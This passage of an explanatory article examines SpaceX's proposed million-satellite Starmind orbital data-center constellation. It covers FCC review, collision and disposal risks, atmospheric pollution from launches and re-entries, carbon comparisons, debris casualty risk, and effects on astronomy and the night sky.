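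SpaceX did not commit to that and instead asked to send some of the satellites to disposal orbits or into orbit around the Sun. It argued that this may be more reliable than letting them sink slowly, which is true if the alternative is waiting a century for air drag to bring them down. But the five-year rule already excludes that wait, so the fair comparison is with a powered descent.

Moving a satellite up into a little-used disposal orbit would avoid most of the traffic it would meet during a powered descent. A satellite coming down from 1,000 km has to cross the altitudes of many others, including the lower Starmind belts and Starlink.

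The disadvantage is that satellites in a disposal orbit are dead and stay there. If SpaceX put 800,000 of them into a band 200 km thick just above 2,000 km, the gas formula gives a possible collision every three or four minutes once their orbits had mixed. The fragments would stay in orbit for thousands of years, and some would be thrown into lower orbits. A disposal orbit could therefore safely take small numbers of satellites, but not most of the fleet.

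Moving old satellites into orbit around the Sun would solve the problem completely, but it would take a lot of propellant. From 1,000 km, a satellite with a powerful engine needs to gain about 3 km per second to escape the Earth. Electric thrusters like Starlink's use propellant very efficiently but push weakly, so the satellite would spiral outward and need about 7 km per second. At the efficiency of Starlink's thrusters, propellant for this would make up about a quarter of the satellite's launch mass. SpaceX has built its business case on very light satellites, so it will probably dispose of nearly all of them by re-entry.

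### The dispute before the FCC

When Amazon objected to how much space Starmind would take up, SpaceX answered that it would occupy 0.005% of the volume between 500 and 2,000 km. The Center for Space Environmentalism called this the "volume" fallacy. The share of space that satellites fill at any moment is a poor measure of collision risk because satellites move so fast. Each one circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, so satellites in the same shell keep crossing each other's paths.

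Keeping the satellites in narrow bands would increase local density, though SpaceX also argued the opposite. Two belts, each less than 60 km thick, would be about 13 times as crowded as if the same satellites were spread evenly from 500 to 2,000 km. Narrow bands do have the advantage of leaving the altitudes between them free for other operators.

Amazon had a direct interest in the lower bands because its broadband satellites fly at 580 km and above, and SpaceX's near-polar lower band reaches 585 km. Amazon had earlier asked the FCC to keep second-generation Starlink satellites at or below 580 km, which SpaceX called an attempt to monopolize an orbit. SpaceX dismissed Viasat's warnings about congestion as arguments the FCC had already rejected. But the FCC had rejected them for constellations of thousands of satellites, far fewer than the one million planned for Starmind at its maximum size.

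The Secure World Foundation was more concerned about all the proposals together. In July it pointed out that the FCC had recently received several applications for orbital data centers, each for tens of thousands of satellites or more (Secure World Foundation's *Comments on Cowboy Space's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026)). Many of the applicants want the same sunlit orbits. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* explains that satellites can follow the line between day and night in either direction, crossing the equator northward at dawn or at dusk. Satellites traveling in opposite directions would meet almost head-on, at about 15 km per second. Companies could prevent this by agreeing on one direction or on separate altitudes for the two directions, but the FCC reviews their applications one by one.

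SpaceX had supplied the required debris analysis only for the bands below 600 km, so the Space Bureau had no figures to approve for the higher bands.

The Bureau similarly deferred Starlink satellites in January because the second-generation satellites were still largely unproven in orbit and higher altitudes raised safety concerns, Outlook Business reported. Any further expansion would depend on how the satellites performed. In the same decision, the Bureau rejected warnings about thousands of satellites that could not maneuver, because few had failed so far. Starting at low altitudes and waiting for evidence makes even more sense for Starmind, because none of its satellites has flown.

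The FCC could also have set a limit on failures. In 2022 it required SpaceX to stop launching second-generation Starlink satellites, pending a review, if the time failed ones spent in orbit added up to 100 years. GeekRadar mentions no such limit in its account of the Starmind order. If 0.1% of the satellites in the lower bands failed, they would spend a combined total of about 300 years in orbit per generation. A similar limit, adjusted for the size of the fleet, would be most useful in the upper bands, where failed satellites would otherwise accumulate for decades.

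### Whose satellites are nearby?

The Canadian satellites that Boucher mentioned include the three in the RADARSAT Constellation, which use radar to monitor sea ice, ships and disasters. They are also in a dawn-dusk orbit, at about 593 km, only 8 km above the top of Starmind's near-polar lower band. The polar satellites of Telesat's planned Lightspeed constellation would fly at about 1,015 km, 13 km above Starmind's highest band. Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites, at 693 km, would be inside one of the bands that still need approval.

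These gaps are wide enough as long as all the satellites hold their altitude. Retired satellites from the lower bands would move down, away from the Canadian satellites, but those from the upper bands would have to pass through RADARSAT's altitude on their way to re-entry.

If SpaceX kept 200,000 of the lower satellites in service and replaced each after five years, it would retire 40,000 a year, and about 10,000 would be descending at any time. They would pass through SpaceX's own Starlink shells, which the FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) places between 340 and 485 km, so SpaceX would have a strong reason to steer them carefully.

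The satellites would also pass the International Space Station, at about 420 km, and China's Tiangong station, at about 390 km. SpaceX has promised NASA detailed schedules and coordination under existing agreements, but it has no such agreement with China. In 2021 China told the United Nations that its station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites, when Starlink had fewer than 2,000 in orbit.

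## What would the launches and re-entries do to the atmosphere?

If all of Starmind's retired satellites burned up, a complete constellation would leave several hundred thousand tons of vaporized material in the upper atmosphere every year, perhaps 25 to 50 times the amount that meteoroids bring in naturally. Scientists have measured spacecraft metals in the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the world's ozone, but have not yet measured any damage from them. In computer models, much smaller amounts change temperatures and winds. The launches would add soot, water vapor and nitrogen oxides, but the amounts are hard to predict because Starship is so new.

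### What rockets leave behind

Near the ground, rain and wind clear most soot from the air within weeks. The stratosphere begins 10 to 15 km up and has almost no rain, so rocket soot can stay there for about three years, according to *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit*. Depending on the fuel, rockets also emit water vapor, nitrogen oxides and chlorine, as Mongabay's *Commercial space race comes with multiple planetary health risks* (2025) explains. Chlorine and nitrogen oxides can destroy ozone, which protects life from most of the Sun's ultraviolet light.

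Connor Barker and Eloise Marais, atmospheric chemists at University College London, studied the pollution from large constellations with colleagues. They analyzed launches and re-entries from 2020 to 2022, as Physics World's *Soot from rocket launches is polluting Earth's upper atmosphere* reported, then projected the emissions to 2029 and ran them through a model of the atmosphere. Launches grew faster in 2023 and 2024 than they had assumed, according to Gizmodo's *The satellite industry boom is driving an untested geoengineering experiment, scientists warn*, so their results for 2029 are probably too low.

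A ton of rocket soot affects the planet's energy balance more than 500 times as strongly as a ton of soot from sources on the ground, according to a conference summary by Barker (2025). It may cool the surface. Soot in the stratosphere absorbs sunlight, so at first the planet takes in more energy, about 6.5 milliwatts per square meter in the 2029 projection. But the warmed stratosphere radiates that heat back to space, leaving the air below with about 6.4 milliwatts per square meter less than before. By comparison, the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air traps more than 2,000 milliwatts per square meter. *Toward a mega megaconstellation of satellites* describes the direction of soot's net effect as unknown.

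The effect on ozone is also small so far. The modeled loss is 0.018%, compared with about 2% from the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricts, according to Live in the Future. Large constellations cause only a tenth of the loss from space activity, because most of their rockets burn kerosene and release no chlorine. SpaceX made a similar point to the FCC in March, citing a 2022 report by Congress's audit agency that put the effect of launches on stratospheric ozone at "much less than 0.1%". That estimate was for the launch rate at the time, which was fewer than 200 a year worldwide.

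### What changes with Starship?

Starship burns methane, which produces less soot per ton than the kerosene Falcon 9 burns. But Starship burns far more fuel per launch, and Marais expects each launch to produce about as much soot as a Falcon 9 launch. If so, 5,000 Starship launches a year would emit about 30 times as much soot as SpaceX's 165 Falcon 9 launches did in 2025. Measurements of Starship's exhaust in flight could change that estimate considerably, because the amount of soot depends on how completely the engines burn their fuel.

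The current Starship burns roughly 1,100 tons of methane per flight, producing about 2,500 tons of water and 3,000 tons of carbon dioxide. At 5,000 flights a year, the water would total about 12 million tons. Water vapor is scarce in the stratosphere, where it affects temperature and takes part in reactions that destroy ozone. In 2022, the Hunga Tonga volcano injected about 150 million tons of water into the stratosphere, around a tenth of the amount normally there. A year of launches would add much less, and some of the water would fall as rain because rockets release it lower down, but unlike the eruption, the launches would continue every year.

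In November 2026, Marais and Barker published a study of the million-satellite plan itself. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Putting One Million SpaceX Data Centers in Space* that they assumed at least 5,000 Starship launches a year. SpaceX would need 2,000 to 6,670 a year just to replace worn-out satellites. Under the study's assumption, total launch emissions would rise more than 150-fold from their 2025 level.

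Rockets would also vent about 60,000 tons of unburned methane a year during fueling and landing, according to Geekweek Interia's *Ekologiczna bomba zegarowa SpaceX. Projekt drastycznie zwiększy emisje gazów*. Methane is a strong greenhouse gas, but this would add only about 0.02% to human methane emissions.

Nitrogen oxides are a more serious concern. A returning ship heats the air in front of it so much that nitrogen and oxygen react to form them. This happens on every return, even when the ship lands intact. SpaceX told the FCC that reusing Starship avoids the need to dispose of upper stages, and a ship that lands intact does leave far less metal in the air than one that burns up. Marais and Barker estimate that re-entries could produce up to 150 times as much nitrogen oxides as they do now.

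To put that in tons, Barker, Marais and McDowell estimated that all re-entries in 2022 produced about 4,200 tons of nitrogen oxides, a third of what meteoroids produce. Multiplying by 150 gives 630,000 tons, or 50 times what meteoroids produce. Marais and Barker based their estimate partly on the Space Shuttle because SpaceX has not published the data they needed. Starship has a different shape and heats the air differently, so the true figure could be well above or below theirs.

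### Metals in the stratosphere

A satellite enters the upper atmosphere at nearly 8 km per second, and the heat vaporizes most of it. Its aluminum combines with oxygen and condenses into tiny particles of aluminum oxide, which sink into the stratosphere over months or years.

In 2023, Daniel Murphy of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported the first direct evidence of these metals in the stratosphere. They used an instrument aboard a NASA research aircraft to vaporize single particles with a laser and identify their contents. About 10% of the larger sulfuric acid particles contained aluminum and other metals from spacecraft. The team recognized the source from the mix of elements, including niobium and hafnium, which rocket makers use in heat-resistant alloys. The team showed that the metals reach the ozone layer but did not determine their effects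 there.

Two years later, scientists detected pollution from a single re-entry, that of a Falcon 9 upper stage over central Europe on 19 February 2025. *Optical and Radar Observations of the February 2025 Falcon 9 Upper-Stage Re-entry* (2026) reconstructs the paths of the fragments. In separate work, a team led by Robin Wing of Germany's Leibniz Institute of Atmospheric Physics pointed a laser at the sky about 20 hours after the re-entry and found ten times the usual amount of lithium at an altitude of 96 km. The team used wind data to trace the lithium to the rocket. Researchers in a private jet have since followed two re-entering satellites to study the pollution, Pultarova (2026) reported in *2 satellites just burned up in Earth's atmosphere*.

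### How much would Starmind add?

The amount of material depends on three numbers:

Material vaporized per year = satellites re-entering per year × mass of each × share that vaporizes

With satellites that last five years, a complete constellation would retire 200,000 of them a year. If each weighed 3 tons, the mass SpaceX used in its May letter to the FCC, and 80% of that vaporized, they would release 480,000 tons of vaporized material a year. If a third of this was aluminum, and all of it turned into oxide, they would produce about 300,000 tons of aluminum oxide a year. The table shows results for smaller fleets under the same assumptions.

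| Source | Satellites re-entering per year | Material added, tons per year | Aluminum oxide, tons per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural meteoroids | – | 10,000–20,000 | About 140 |
| All re-entries in 2022 | – | Roughly 1,000 | 960 |
| Starmind, 50,000 satellites | 10,000 | 24,000 | 15,000 |
| Starmind, 200,000 satellites | 40,000 | 96,000 | 60,000 |
| Starmind, complete | 200,000 | 480,000 | 300,000 |

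*Toward a mega megaconstellation of satellites* gives the figure for natural inflow, and Barker and colleagues give both present-day oxide figures. The estimate of 1,000 tons for 2022 is based on the assumption that about half of the mass that vaporized that year was aluminum, which is plausible because rocket stages contain a lot of it.

Meteoroids contain very little aluminum, so comparing total mass understates how unusual satellites are. Re-entries already add seven times as much aluminum oxide as meteoroids do, and a complete Starmind would add about 2,000 times as much. Even 50,000 satellites, a plausible fleet for 2040, would add more material than meteoroids do. Marais (2026) warned in a November essay on Starmind, *SpaceX plans to launch a million new satellites*, that material from re-entries could soon exceed the amount from meteoroids.

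Each number in the calculation is uncertain:

- Satellites lasting ten years would halve the number re-entering, and some might never re-enter at all.
- Estimates of each satellite's mass run from 2 tons, in Scientific American's *It’s time to speak out against the unchecked growth of satellite megaconstellations*, to 7.5 tons, in *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit*. At 7.5 tons, the total would be 1.2 million tons a year.
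- The share that vaporizes depends on the design, since thin solar panels burn up more easily than solid blocks of metal.
- SpaceX hasn't disclosed what the satellites are made of, so the aluminum content is a guess.

The article that gives the 7.5-ton estimate also puts the metal re-entering each year at "tens or even hundreds of tons", which is far too low. At 7.5 tons each, 100 satellites would weigh 750 tons, and SpaceX would retire more than 500 a day from a complete constellation.

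Marais and Barker's study puts the vaporized material at about 200,000 tons a year, less than half the figure in the table, probably because it counts only some of the satellites as burning up. They assumed 5,000 flights a year carrying 200 tons each. That is a million tons, or 5 tons for each of 200,000 satellites. If only the 40,000 satellites from the lower bands burned up, they would account for exactly 200,000 tons.

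### What might the metals do?

Aluminum oxide can damage ozone without being used up. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is in compounds that do not attack ozone, but reactions on the surface of aluminum oxide particles can turn these into compounds that do. The particles also absorb and scatter radiation, which changes the temperature around them, and they may affect how clouds form over the poles. Scientists know these mechanisms exist but do not know how fast they would work on particles from real satellites, which also contain copper, lithium and other metals.

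In 2025 Christopher Maloney and colleagues modelled the effects of re-entries releasing 10,000 tons of aluminum oxide a year, about ten times the 2022 amount. In the model, the particles accumulated between altitudes of about 10 and 30 km, where most of the ozone is, as Futurism's *Burning Up* reported. They changed heating rates higher up and altered the polar vortex, the ring of strong winds that circles each pole in winter. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, these changes weakened the springtime ozone hole. That would help ozone in one region and season, but it doesn't show that metals from re-entries would benefit the ozone layer as a whole.

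A complete Starmind could release about 30 times as much as that model included. Multiplying the model's results by 30 would not give a reliable estimate, because the particles would clump together, sink faster and change the winds that carry them. An essay by scientists, republished by Universe Monitor as *A new space race could turn our atmosphere into a 'crematorium'*, estimates that a million satellites could leave about a million tons of aluminum oxide in the atmosphere. That agrees with the table if the particles stay aloft for a little over three years. A million tons is about as much material as geoengineering proposals would inject in a year to cool the planet.

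According to Tangermann, Marais and Barker had too little information about the satellites' materials for their study to estimate the effect of the metals, so the plan's largest source of pollution is also the one scientists understand least.

### SpaceX's answers

SpaceX accepted in its March reply that questions about launches and re-entries were reasonable. It promised to work with NASA, the National Science Foundation and the European Space Agency to improve their models. It is also developing software to schedule re-entries for times when scientists are ready to observe them. This would help researchers, who have rarely known far enough in advance where to point their instruments.

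SpaceX also plans to start with far fewer satellites than the maximum and adjust if measurements show a problem. This would work better for launch exhaust than for metals, because satellites launched in 2028 would not retire until about 2033, and their metals could take more years to settle into the ozone layer. If scientists found serious damage in late 2035, when the licence requires 100,000 satellites, SpaceX could stop launching, but it would still have to dispose of all of them.

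SpaceX pointed out that the FCC had already found no significant effect from aluminum oxide, based partly on two European Space Agency studies in which the impact of re-entering spacecraft was negligible compared with that of other human activities. The FCC relied on those studies in 2022, when Starlink had only a few thousand satellites. They are weak evidence about a constellation that could release hundreds of times as much aluminum oxide as all re-entries did that year.

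Keeping old satellites out of the atmosphere would prevent the metal pollution they cause when they burn up. *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* calculates that SpaceX's May letter commits only about 40,000 of the 200,000 satellites retired each year to burning up. Sending all the others into orbit around the Sun would cut the metal pollution by 80%. But the extra propellant would require about a third more launches for those satellites, which would produce more exhaust.

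### Would orbital data centers save carbon?

SpaceX told the FCC that orbital data centers would be better for the environment than those on the ground. Supplying a complete Starmind's 120 gigawatts from the US grid instead would emit about 390 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, about 1% of the world's total.

Launches would offset some or all of this. An AI1 satellite that ran at 120 kilowatts for five years would use about 5.3 million kilowatt-hours. If each Starship carried 33 satellites, the emissions per kilowatt-hour would be:

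| Source | Grams of CO₂ equivalent per kWh |
|---|---|
| Electricity from the US grid | About 370 |
| Launch, carbon dioxide from burning methane only | 17 |
| Launch, Andrew Wilson's estimate | 440 |

Wilson, who studies space sustainability at Glasgow Caledonian University, estimates that each Starship launch produces emissions equivalent to 76,000 tons of carbon dioxide. Burning the methane accounts for only about 3,000 tons. The rest presumably includes emissions from making the rocket and its fuel, and the warming from soot and water vapor high in the atmosphere. If soot accounts for much of the total, the estimate is very uncertain, because in Barker's model, rocket soot cools the surface.

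The published comparisons are less favorable to SpaceX. *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (2025) found that computing in orbit could cause up to ten times the emissions of computing on the ground, mainly because of launch and re-entry. Sky & Telescope's *SpaceX aims to launch 1 million AI data center satellites* cites a 2025 study in which launch and re-entry emissions outweighed the savings from solar power and cooling in space, given current technology. These results depend heavily on how much computing each kilogram provides, and AI1 is meant to provide far more per kilogram than existing satellites. If SpaceX achieves its claimed 70 kilowatts per ton and reuses Starship many times, computing in orbit could well produce lower emissions than a gas-powered data center.

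Starmind would have more trouble emitting less than a data center on the ground that runs on solar power. Solar electricity on the ground causes about 40 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour over the panels' life, and batteries add to that. Making Starmind's own solar panels would probably add about 20 grams to the launch figure. Orbital data centers would save carbon only if they replaced data centers on the ground, and SpaceX is building both.

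### Could falling debris hurt someone?

NASA requires a re-entering object to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone, according to *Space Sustainability* (2026). That limit is strict for one satellite, but if 200,000 of a million satellites re-entered each year and each just met it, they would cause an average of 20 casualties a year.

The real risk would probably be much lower. *Cow-culation* (Lawler, Bannister and Revell, 2026), an April Fools' paper about the danger to New Zealand's cattle, cites a serious study that found a 20% chance of a human casualty from 30,000 Starlink re-entries if one dangerous piece of each satellite reached the ground. At the same rate, the 40,000 re-entries a year from Starmind's lower bands would have about a one-in-four chance of hurting someone each year, and 200,000 re-entries a year would cause an average of about three casualties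 every two years. A satellite that burned up completely would pose no such risk, but AI1 would be several times as heavy as most Starlink satellites, and more than one piece of it might survive.

Some parts survive re-entry and reach the ground. Fragments of the Falcon 9 stage that re-entered in February 2025 landed in Poland, including a tank that fell at a business site near Poznań. Nobody was hurt.

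Engineers can lower the risk from falling debris by choosing materials that burn up easily, but everything that burns up stays in the air as pollution. They can also aim the satellites at empty ocean, but electric thrusters like Starlink's don't control the landing zone as precisely as a large rocket engine.

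## What would Starmind do to astronomy and the night sky?

The complete Starmind constellation would leave streaks across many telescope images taken near dusk and dawn. The number of satellites visible to the naked eye would depend on how much SpaceX could dim them, and published estimates range from a few to tens of thousands at once. Even dim satellites show up in telescope images, so astronomers also want to limit the number of satellites. Olivier Hainaut of the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs large telescopes in Chile, puts the limit at about 100,000 across all operators. The FCC already lets SpaceX deploy nearly twice that many.

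### How satellites spoil observations

Satellites reflect sunlight. A telescope follows the stars during an exposure, so a satellite that crosses its view leaves a bright line. The line hides whatever lies behind it, and its edges make nearby stars and galaxies harder to measure.

Satellites also brighten the whole sky. The air scatters some of their light, as it does moonlight, and instruments that can't distinguish individual satellites record their combined light as a faint glow. Exposure times for faint objects rise in proportion to the sky's brightness, so a 20% brighter sky requires 20% longer exposures.

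Astronomers describe how bright an object looks from Earth by its apparent magnitude. A lower number means a brighter object. A difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness, so one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5. The star Vega has a magnitude of 0, and Venus can reach about −4. People can see stars down to a magnitude of 6 or 7 in a very dark place.

The International Astronomical Union recommends that satellites orbiting at or below 550 km be fainter than magnitude 7. Higher satellites should be fainter still, because they cross the view more slowly and each pixel collects more of their light. At 1,000 km, the limit is about magnitude 7.6, according to the American Astronomical Society. The union also asks operators to keep satellites below 600 km.

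### Why Starmind would stay lit after sunset

The Sun still shines on satellites after it has set on the ground. Near the equator, a satellite directly overhead at 550 km stays lit for about an hour and a half after sunset, and one at 1,000 km for about two hours. Satellites low in the west stay lit longer than those overhead. The 600 km recommendation exists because higher satellites stay lit longer, and nearly all of SpaceX's March layout would break it. Because of debris, the FCC has for now confined SpaceX to lower altitudes, which also helps astronomers.

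The satellites in dawn-dusk orbits are almost always in sunlight, so their visibility depends on whether they are above the horizon. Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026), in *Rings in the Sky*, modeled these orbits and found that Starmind would form two crossed rings around the Earth, close to the line between day and night. At middle latitudes, the rings would be high in the sky at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. and would move quickly across it over the next two hours. In summer this would happen mostly in daylight, but in winter the sky would already be getting dark. Beyond 60 degrees north or south, part of a ring would stay in view all night in winter.

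The other half of the constellation, in the 30-degree orbits, would be in shadow for more of the night. But it would be densest over the tropics and subtropics, where many of the world's largest telescopes are located, in Chile, Hawaii and the Canary Islands.

### How did the ESO study reach a limit of 100,000?

In *Large or bright satellite constellations*, Hainaut (2026) calculated the average number of sunlit satellites in each part of the sky. He then estimated how many streaks would cross an image and how much of the image they would spoil, assuming each streak is 5 arcseconds wide, or about 1/360 of the Moon's width. To find how much the satellites would brighten the sky, he adapted a model of scattered moonlight and checked it against observations of light from the Moon and stars.

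He applied this to two cameras in Chile. The one on ESO's Very Large Telescope (VLT) photographs a small patch of sky for about five minutes. The one at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory takes 15-second exposures of an area seven times as wide as the full Moon. The table gives his results for about an hour and 40 minutes after sunset. Each range covers views from directly overhead to 30 degrees above the horizon on the Sun's side, where satellites are most numerous.

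| Satellites | Magnitude at 550 km | VLT image lost | Rubin image lost | Sky brightening from scattered light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,526 from planned broadband constellations | 7 | 0.1–0.6% | – | 0.01–0.02% |
| 1 million from Starmind | 7 | 6–16% | 1–3% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 1 million from Starmind | 6 | – | 39% to all | 0.3–0.4% |
| 1 million from Starmind | 5 | – | All | 0.7–0.9% |
| 5,000 mirrors from Reflect Orbital | −4.3 | 0.02–0.07% | 3–12% | 20–30% |
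| 50,000 mirrors from Reflect Orbital | −4.3 | 0.2–0.7% | 31% to all | 200–300% |

If Starmind's satellites were magnitude 7, they would leave an average of four streaks on a VLT image of the sky straight overhead and nearly 12 on an image taken lower in the sky. The VLT camera would be affected more than Rubin's in this case because its exposures are 20 times as long. Rubin has since lengthened its exposures to 30 seconds, which doubles its losses.

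A bright satellite overloads the detectors in Rubin's camera, and the electronics then produce ghost copies of the streak in neighboring parts of the image. Hainaut assumed that this begins at about magnitude 7, which is why making the satellites only one magnitude brighter has such a large effect in the table.

Spectrographs, which split light into its colors, often can't detect a passing satellite, so its light mixes unnoticed into the measurement. At magnitude 7, Starmind's satellites would add 0.6% to 1.5% to the background that spectrographs record. The best observatory sites keep all light pollution below 1%.

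Hainaut based his limit on losses that observatories already accept. The VLT loses about 10% of its data to bad weather and up to 3% to equipment failures, and preventing more of those failures would cost too much to be worthwhile. He scaled up a typical mix of broadband satellites, all at magnitude 7, and concluded that losses would stay below 3% as long as there were no more than about 100,000 satellites.

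That figure is cautious. A tenth of the losses he calculated for Starmind would be 0.6% overhead, 1.6% lower in the sky and 2.8% in the most crowded part, so only the last is close to 3%. In the directions shown in the table, losses would reach 3% at roughly 190,000 to 500,000 satellites. Hainaut told Jain, who covered the study for Live Science, that 100,000 "is not a hard number".

But the limit covers all operators' satellites, and the other broadband constellations in his study would use up almost two thirds of it, leaving room for about 35,000 from Starmind. Even the smallest fleet SpaceX might plausibly have in 2040, about 50,000 satellites, would exceed that.

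Hainaut's Starmind calculation probably overstates the losses late at night, because he spread the dawn-dusk satellites evenly around the Earth instead of modeling the two rings. He noted that these satellites would be above the horizon only around twilight. He found that the VLT would lose more than 1% of each image for most of the night, with a break of about two hours in spring and autumn, four in winter and none in summer. With the actual orbits, the break would probably be longer.

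### Which damage comes from the mirrors?

The largest increases in sky brightness in Hainaut's study come from the large orbiting mirrors planned by Reflect Orbital, a California startup that wants to sell sunlight at night. Each mirror would light an area about 5 km across. The company applied to the FCC in July 2025 and hopes to deploy up to 50,000 mirrors, according to Astronomy's *New satellite constellations could ruin the night sky, astronomers warn*. The FCC has licensed its first satellite, Earendil-1.

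Hainaut assumed mirrors of about 3,000 square meters, aimed away from observatories. Each would still look about as bright as Venus from outside its beam. Fifty thousand of them would make the night sky over a remote observatory three to four times as bright as it is now, similar to the sky at the edge of a suburb. A million Starmind satellites at magnitude 7 would together scatter less than a thousandth as much light.

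The estimate for the mirrors is uncertain. Hainaut assumed that only a tenth of the sunlight would stay in the beam and the rest would scatter widely, because a thin sheet unfolded in space will have wrinkles and deteriorate. If the mirrors kept nine tenths of the light in the beam, the stray light would be nine times weaker, and 5,000 mirrors would brighten the sky by only 2% to 3%.

ESO's press release on the study, *Beyond the limit*, counted both projects in a total of more than 1.7 million proposed satellites and warned of "devastating consequences for astronomy". Starmind makes up more than half of that total. The company E-Space accounts for over 300,000 and two Chinese constellations for nearly 100,000 each. Hainaut told Laser Focus World's *How many satellites and mirrors lighting up the night sky* that some of these would never fly, but that new proposals would replace them, so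 1.7 million was a good estimate for roughly ten years from now. So many satellites by then is very unlikely, because SpaceX probably could not launch its own million by 2040.

### The Rubin Observatory and the search for asteroids

Rubin is beginning a ten-year survey of the southern sky, repeatedly photographing the same areas to find anything that moves or changes. In *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers*, Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026) simulated a year of this survey with 998,240 Starmind satellites in the orbits from SpaceX's March filing, including the dawn-dusk rings.

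On an average night, the satellites left about 60,000 sunlit streaks. At some times of year, more than 80% of the images had at least one streak, but the yearly average was about 20% because the satellites were in shadow or below the horizon for much of the night. Near twilight, a typical image had about 100 streaks, and on most nights images lost an average of 5% to 10% of their pixels. The worst image lost 96% of its pixels.

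These satellites were much brighter than magnitude 7, yet Rubin lost far less data than in Hainaut's study, mainly because the two studies treated ghost streaks differently. Hainaut counted a large part of the image as lost whenever a satellite was brighter than magnitude 7. Jangid and colleagues removed a strip around each streak and counted whole detectors as lost only for satellites brighter than magnitude 2, a rule they checked against a few very bright streaks in Rubin's early images. Their approach seems more realistic, though they ignored streaks that are too faint to detect but can still distort measurements. If they are right, Rubin would keep most of its data even if SpaceX missed its brightness target.

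Jangid and colleagues were more pessimistic than Hainaut about the brightness of the sky. They found that Starmind could add more than ten times the sky's natural light in some colors near twilight on moonless nights. The two results describe different conditions. Hainaut considered fainter, evenly spread satellites at a darker time of night, while Jangid and colleagues included bright rings of satellites that stand high in the sky at twilight.

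Astronomers search at twilight for asteroids that orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does. These asteroids never appear far from the Sun, so astronomers can see them only low in the sky, shortly after sunset or before sunrise. Some could hit the Earth, and they are hard to find from the ground any other way.

Losing a few percent of each image can make Rubin miss a much larger share of new asteroids. Its software normally identifies a new asteroid from six detections, two on each of three nights. If streaks hid 10% of every image, all six detections would survive only 53% of the time. If they hid 5%, all six would survive 74% of the time. Rubin would usually get more chances on later nights, but objects near the Sun are visible for shorter periods, and a delay matters most for an asteroid already heading toward Earth.

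A smaller Starmind would do less damage, but the damage would not fall in proportion to the number of satellites. Jangid and colleagues found that a tenth of the satellites would cause an average twilight loss of 2.3%, though one image still lost 87%. By the calculation above, all six detections would then survive 87% of the time.

The timing also helps Rubin. Its survey should end in about 2036, and the licence does not require 100,000 satellites until November 2035. If SpaceX only just met its deadlines, Rubin would finish most of its work before the fleet grew large. Telescopes that open later, such as ESO's Extremely Large Telescope in Chile, would operate under a large fleet for much more of their lifetimes.

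### Telescopes in orbit

The satellites would also affect space telescopes in low Earth orbit. Hubble orbits lower than the Starmind satellites would, so it would have to look out through them. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, the NASA scientists Borlaff, Marcum and Howell simulated images from Hubble and three other telescopes with up to a million satellites in orbit. The simulations included light from the Sun, Earth and Moon as well as the satellites' own heat, according to *Low Earth orbit space telescopes are getting blocked by internet satellites*, an article about the study. With about 560,000 satellites, streaks crossed more than a third of Hubble's images and over 96% of those from the other three telescopes.

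Hubble would be affected less than the three other telescopes, NASA's SPHEREx, China's Xuntian and Europe's planned ARRAKIHS, because it views a much smaller patch of sky at a time. The James Webb Space Telescope would not be affected because it is 1.5 million km away. NASA has also warned that laser links between satellites could disturb sensitive instruments and the cameras that spacecraft use to find their direction. SpaceX promised to share technical details with the agency and work out ways to avoid this.

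### What would people see?

Boley and colleagues calculated what a person at 30 degrees north would see at 6 p.m. on the winter solstice. About 79,000 Starmind satellites would be brighter than magnitude 5 and at least 10 degrees above the horizon, compared with about 470 stars. Many of the satellites would be visible even from cities. At midnight, people near the poles could still see tens of thousands of them.

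This is close to a worst case. It includes about 1.2 million satellites, the sum of the maximums in SpaceX's May letter, and treats each as a dull sphere with a cross-section of 800 square meters, which is not how SpaceX plans to build them. Hainaut's much lower estimate is that close to 2,000 satellites would be visible about an hour after sunset if they were one or two magnitudes brighter than recommended. That would still change the sky noticeably, since a person in a dark place can see perhaps 4,000 stars.

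Some of the most alarming predictions are about other designs, with solar arrays that would each have about 20,000 times the area of a Starmind satellite. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) describes arrays 4 km on each side that would look nearly as wide as the Moon and far outshine every star. *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (2026) uses arrays of the same area to argue that satellites lit only by the Moon could affect observations all night.

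### Can SpaceX make the satellites faint enough?

SpaceX told the FCC in March that it aims to keep the satellites fainter than magnitude 7 and has made this a basic design requirement. It is testing ways to shade the satellites' bodies, radiators and solar arrays or turn them away from the ground. It is also developing computer models that predict the satellites' brightness from how their materials reflect light.

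SpaceX has had mixed results in making its Starlink satellites fainter. The first ones were about magnitude 5. SpaceX tried dark coatings and sunshades, then covered the underside of later satellites with a mirror film that reflects sunlight away from the Earth. According to figures Hainaut cites, an improved version of the film scatters about 100 times less light than an earlier one. SpaceX has shared its findings with other companies, and few operators have tried as hard. Even so, the American Astronomical Society pointed out in its reply that most Starlink satellites are still brighter than magnitude 7.

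Starmind's satellites would be harder to dim because they are so large. An early Starlink satellite had about 22 square meters of solar array, and AI1 would have about 700. If brightness were proportional to area, an undimmed AI1 satellite would be about magnitude 1 at 550 km, and SpaceX would have to make it 200 times fainter to reach its target. Under the model that Boley and colleagues used, SpaceX would have to make it about 1,000 times fainter. SpaceX has since told the FCC that the satellites could have an area of 1,500 square meters, nearly twice the earlier figure.

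But the direction a surface faces can matter more than its size. A flat panel seen from behind or edge-on reflects very little light toward the viewer. People on the dark side of the Earth would see the dawn-dusk rings from behind, so the sunlit faces of the solar arrays would mostly point away from them. Hainaut has said the AI1 design appears to use this effect, with a narrow end pointing at the Earth and the reflective surfaces tilted away. He expects the satellites to look about as bright as Starlink's.

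The satellites in 30-degree orbits would be harder to hide. After sunset, the sunlit sides of those in the eastern sky would face the observer. SpaceX could tilt the solar arrays to send reflections elsewhere, and a 20-degree tilt would reduce their power by only about 6%.

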